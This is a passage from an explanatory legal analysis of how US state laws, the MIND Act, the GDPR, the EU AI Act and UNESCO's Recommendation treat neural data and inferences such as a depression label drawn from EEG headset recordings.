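The peripheral nervous system consists of the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord, or central nervous system, to the rest of the body. Including these nerves in the definition greatly widens the law, since every movement depends on them. TechNet, a technology industry group, told California legislators that under such a wide definition, data about how someone moves a computer mouse could count as sensitive. It also warned that the bill could discourage systems that monitor drivers' eyes for signs of fatigue.

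*SB 1223* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, accepts part of this objection. According to the analysis, legislators excluded inferences from nonneural information because otherwise any measurement of a person might count as sensitive. The definition therefore excludes pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate. It includes EEG and fMRI, although they too measure nerve cell activity indirectly.

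Connecticut avoids the problem by leaving out the peripheral nervous system, but its definition misses some devices that decode speech. Madishetty's decoder isn't covered because it reads electrical signals from facial muscles and does not measure the brain or spinal cord, though it could reveal more of what someone is silently mouthing than an EEG headset could. Under California's definition, a court would have to decide whether recording the muscle signals counts as measuring the nerves or only a physical effect of their activity.

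The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) classifies neural data as "biological data", which count as sensitive only when someone uses them, or intends to use them, "for identification purposes". For example, a meditation company that uses EEG to estimate a customer's mood already knows who she is, so her data may not count as sensitive. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that the law may cover few, if any, consumer uses of neural data.

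Some of the act's wording supports a wider reading. Its opening declaration lists biological data and neural data separately, and applies the identification condition only to biological data. The definition states without qualification that biological data "includes neural data". A judge could conclude that the legislature meant to protect all neural data, especially since the declaration is about health, emotions and mental states, and describes neural data as inherently capable of identifying people. But the narrower reading follows the operative text more closely, and a company would have good reason to prefer it.

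### Montana's missing companies

The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added neural data to a genetic privacy law. As written, it gives people strong rights. A company must obtain express consent before collecting neurotechnology data, separate consent before disclosing it to most third parties, and consent again before selling it or giving it to an insurer or employer. Customers can later see the data, delete it and withdraw their consent.

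These duties apply only to an "entity", and the legislature kept the older law's definition of that term. An entity either sells genetic tests directly to consumers or "collects, uses, or analyzes genetic data". A company that sells only EEG headsets does neither. Victory thinks legislators may have carried over the definition by accident, but a court might still have to apply it as written.

The same drafting that might miss the headset company could burden research. A university laboratory that collects DNA and EEG from the same volunteers counts as an entity under the law because it handles genetic data. The general research exemption covers organisations that work only on "genetic data or biological samples" and does not mention brain recordings. Montana has a separate provision for clinical trials, but other studies that combine genetics and EEG may fall outside both and so be regulated.

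The act's limits on government access don't depend on its definition of an entity, so a Montana headset user may have better protection from the police than from the company that sold her the headset. State agencies need specific legal authority, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena to collect or use neurotechnology data. To get search results from a consumer neurotechnology database, police need a warrant or subpoena issued by a court on a finding of probable cause, unless the person has waived her privacy.

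### Is a decoded sentence neural data?

None of the four definitions mentions text that a language model writes from a brain recording. The woman could argue that the sentence exists only because a device measured her brain, so it is information that the measurement generated. California's exclusion doesn't obviously defeat this argument, because it excludes data inferred from nonneural information, and the company inferred her sentence from EEG.

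The company could argue that the words came from the language model. If the EEG indicated only low alertness and the model turned this into "I can't see the point of any of this", most of the sentence came from patterns in the model's training text, which is nonneural information. By this argument, the more a decoder invents, the less legal protection its output receives. That would be bad for her, since an invented sentence can do as much damage as an accurate one.

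A blind control would be relevant evidence in such a dispute. If the system writes equally good sentences from noise, the company could argue more strongly that its output isn't neural data. But it would also have to admit that its product doesn't decode anything, which could expose it to a claim for misleading its customers.

Legislators could avoid the argument by writing laws that cover any output that a company presents as information about a person's mental state and attributes to a neural recording. These laws would apply regardless of where each word came from.

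### What the label triggers

The depression label is easier to classify because these privacy laws also protect health information. Colorado's law covers personal data that reveal a mental health condition, and the state attorney general's rules extend this to inferences. In California, sensitive information includes anything a business collects and analyses about a consumer's health. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) covers any personal data a company "uses to identify" a mental health condition, diagnosis or status.

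Connecticut's wording also handles errors well because it depends on what the company uses the data for. If the company uses the sentence to classify the woman as depressed, the data qualify even if she is not depressed. Under a rule that covers only data "revealing" a condition, the company could argue that a false label reveals nothing.

The practical effect of protection also varies. Connecticut and Colorado generally require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. In Connecticut, agreeing to broad terms of use does not count as consent, and customers can ask to see what a company has inferred about them. If a company uses an automated profile in a decision about a loan, a job or insurance, the customer can also question the result and learn the reason for it, where feasible.

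California instead lets the company start processing and gives the customer a right to limit it. Victory points out that this right applies only when a business uses sensitive information to infer characteristics about someone. The woman's case would meet that condition because the company inferred her characteristics.

Size matters as well. Suppose a start-up has 8,000 customers in each state, $5 million in revenue and no income from selling data. California's and Colorado's laws would not apply to it, because both have higher thresholds. Connecticut's 2025 act applies to any company that processes sensitive data, however few customers it has, apart from data it handles only to complete payments. (The legislature amended the same part of the law again in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026).)

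Workers often get less protection than customers. Connecticut's definition of a consumer excludes people acting as employees, and Colorado has a similar exclusion. If a haulage firm required the woman to wear the same headset, she could not use either law against her employer. California's law does protect employees. Connecticut also exempts universities, nonprofit organisations and much medical research. This reduces the burden on laboratories, but people who take part in their studies have to rely on research ethics rules.

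Enforcement is mostly up to public officials. Connecticut's attorney general enforces its law, and Colorado's attorney general and district attorneys can enforce theirs. Californians can sue under their law only over certain data breaches. None of the three laws would have allowed Girardi to sue over his complaint about access and consent.

### Newer state laws

Delaware has a simpler way to cover inferences. House Bill 380, which Governor Matt Meyer signed on 2 September 2026, adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data from 1 January 2027. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), it also treats inferences from other data as sensitive when someone uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. The same basic rule would therefore apply whether a company infers depression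 from EEG, heart rate or chat messages.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes further restrictions. A company may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the customer requested, and only with clear notice and consent. Employers also have a new duty to tell an applicant when they use a report from a company to refuse her a job, and she can ask for a human review where this is technically feasible.

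Delaware's law is evidence against a political argument the Neurorights Foundation made a few months earlier. In April 2026, the foundation advised states to protect only neural data and leave inferences from other body sensors for separate legislation. It reported that all four earlier states had considered and rejected the wider approach, partly because companies that collect that sensor data opposed it. The American Medical Association had also adopted a policy against defining neural data to include inferences from nonneural data.

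The foundation may be right that a wider definition of neural data would fail. Delaware avoided the need for one by keeping neural data as one category and writing a general rule for inferences, which is closer to what advocates of regulating use and inference want. Washington State's 2023 health data law had already taken a similar approach. It covers health information that companies infer with machine learning and lets consumers sue.

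Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some proposals in other legislatures include information derived from behaviour in the definition of neural data, while others exclude it. Virginia's bill would classify neural data as biometric data.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity, among others. It took effect on 18 May 2026, but it doesn't define neural data, create penalties or name an enforcer. One clause gives each individual a right to "change an individual's decision regarding neurotechnology", which presumably means their own decision. An advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions and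 protections.

A more practical Vermont law will follow in 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* describes a general privacy act much like Connecticut's, with extra protection for consumer health data. Under that act, the woman's claim would rest mainly on the depression label. The neurological rights act states her right more forcefully but gives her no obvious procedure for enforcing it.

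### The MIND Act

The *MIND Act of 2025*, a bill that US Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced in September 2025, would not give her new rights either. It would give the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, a year to study how companies and public bodies collect and use neural data, which existing laws apply, and where those laws fall short. It would authorise $10 million for the work.

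Besides brain recordings, the study would cover "other related data", which the bill defines as biometric, physiological or behavioural information that someone can use to infer mental states or neurological conditions. Examples include heart rate variability, eye movements, voice and sleep patterns. The Commission would have to recommend which uses government should prohibit even when a person consents, and would have to consider separate consent for using neural data in computational models of the brain.

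The bill's only binding restrictions apply to federal agencies. After the study, officials would write rules on which neurotechnologies an agency may buy or operate, and agencies would have to follow them a year later. A private headset company would face no new duties unless Congress passed another law.

The MIND Act was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *MIND Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The privacy group EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would override a broad range of state privacy laws and prevent states from strengthening them. EPIC is not neutral, having testified in favour of Delaware's bill, but the risk is real for any right that exists only in state law.

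### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, including opinions and predictions as well as measurements. It doesn't mention neural data, but if the headset company links the recording, features, sentence and label to the woman's account, all four are her personal data.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including health data. The company would normally need her explicit consent to process such data. The depression label is clearly health data, but the data from earlier stages qualifies less clearly. An ordinary reader may learn nothing about her health from a raw EEG trace. However, the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that a spouse's name could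 be sensitive because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. A company that records EEG to estimate mood would find it hard to argue that the recording has nothing to do with health.

In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court also held that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The woman would not have to prove that she was depressed, or that the decoder had read her correctly, to get the extra protection. She could also ask the company to correct the label.

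Article 9 covers biometric data only when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely, so brain recordings do not automatically qualify as sensitive biometric data. Colorado's law has a similar condition, but it matters less in Europe because the health category is so broad. A recording that revealed only which advertisement the woman preferred might still get no more than ordinary protection.

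The second stage creates another uncertainty. Suppose the cloud service receives the features under a random number and has no realistic way to learn whose they are. In September 2025 the Court held that such data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The headset company can connect the number to the woman, so it still has duties towards her. The cloud service may have fewer duties if it later uses the features for its own model.

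Under the GDPR, EU or national law can permit scientific research on sensitive data without new consent, subject to safeguards. National rules differ, so a laboratory in one country may be unable to use a recording on the same terms as its partner in another.

People can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and serious violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the woman may never find out about the label. She has a right to ask for it, but she first needs some reason to suspect that a meditation company has been diagnosing her.

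### Emotion recognition and manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates what an AI system does, so recording EEG alone doesn't bring a company under it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data includes data about physical or physiological characteristics and, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data can identify a person, so EEG probably qualifies.

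Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission concluded that the medical exception does not cover a system that detects burnout or depression at work. An employer who used the headset to find depressed workers would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if the workers had agreed. The guidelines don't bind courts, which might see depression as a medical condition rather than an emotion.

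The Act's prohibition on emotion recognition probably does not cover the haulage firm's drowsiness headset. The explanatory text distinguishes emotions such as sadness and anger from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example of what is not emotion recognition. The prohibition could apply if the firm updated the headset to estimate whether drivers were unhappy.

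The ban doesn't protect the woman at home. Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is a "high-risk" use, so developers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The Act separately requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. If the company advertised its product as a way to diagnose depression, it would also have to comply with EU rules on medical devices, though it might try to avoid them by calling the label "low mood".

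The language model also creates a possible loophole. The Commission's guidelines say that inferring emotions from written text alone is not emotion recognition under the Act, because text isn't biometric data. Suppose one company turns the EEG into a sentence and sells it to another, which uses it to estimate the woman's mood. The second company could argue that it analysed only text. A regulator should consider the whole process, since the text would not exist without the recording, but the Act doesn't explicitly settle the point. The GDPR would still apply to both companies.

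The Act's rules on manipulation might protect the woman if the app used the label to influence her. The Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities linked to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. The explanatory text mentions "machine-brain interfaces" as a technology that could make manipulation easier.

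The requirement of significant harm limits this protection. If the app changes its music to keep her listening for another ten minutes, the prohibition probably doesn't apply. If it detects that she feels hopeless and then pressures her into an expensive treatment that doesn't work, she has a stronger case. Many of the effects that worry the European Group on Ethics build up through small adjustments over months, and proving which adjustment caused the harm would be difficult.

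### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation covers neurotechnology from design to disposal and addresses research organisations and private companies as well as governments, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*.

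UNESCO's Recommendation covers more kinds of data than most of the binding laws. Besides data measured from the nervous system, it includes the "indirect neural data" that eye trackers and heart monitors collect. A brochure from UNESCO national commissions similarly refers to "neural data or other data that may be used to infer mental states". The Recommendation could therefore apply to every stage of the headset case, and to a watch that estimated depression from the woman's pulse.

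UNESCO's categories are so broad that if a national legislature copied them into a strict consent law, a laboratory studying heart rate during sleep might have to follow the same procedure as one implanting electrodes. A statute with fines needs clearer limits than a recommendation, which can leave room for judgement about which safeguards suit which data.

ITEdgeNews' *Ethics of neurotechnology* reports that UNESCO advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology by children and young people, whose brains are still developing. UNESCO also warns against using it at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. It wants governments to regulate products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, partly by making sure consumers get clear information.

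Most of what the headset company did would violate these standards. Its customer agreed to use a meditation aid, so she didn't explicitly consent to an assessment of her mental health. The advice on children would also cover the Chinese school's concentration headbands, since they weren't used for treatment. The life-cycle approach is useful for AI because a language model in the app is part of the service. A company therefore could not meet the standard by being open about its sensors while hiding how it writes and interprets the text. UNESCO's separate 2021 recommendation on AI ethics also applies to such models.

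None of this gives the woman a claim against the company, because the Recommendation isn't legally binding. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit a new recommendation to their national authorities within a year, but doesn't require them to adopt it. The United States, where EMOTIV has its headquarters, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

The Recommendation can still influence binding law. Chile's Supreme Court cited international standards in the EMOTIV case, including an earlier declaration on science from a UNESCO conference. A court deciding whether a company obtained proper consent could also cite the new Recommendation, and Vermont legislators, who need definitions by January, could borrow from it.
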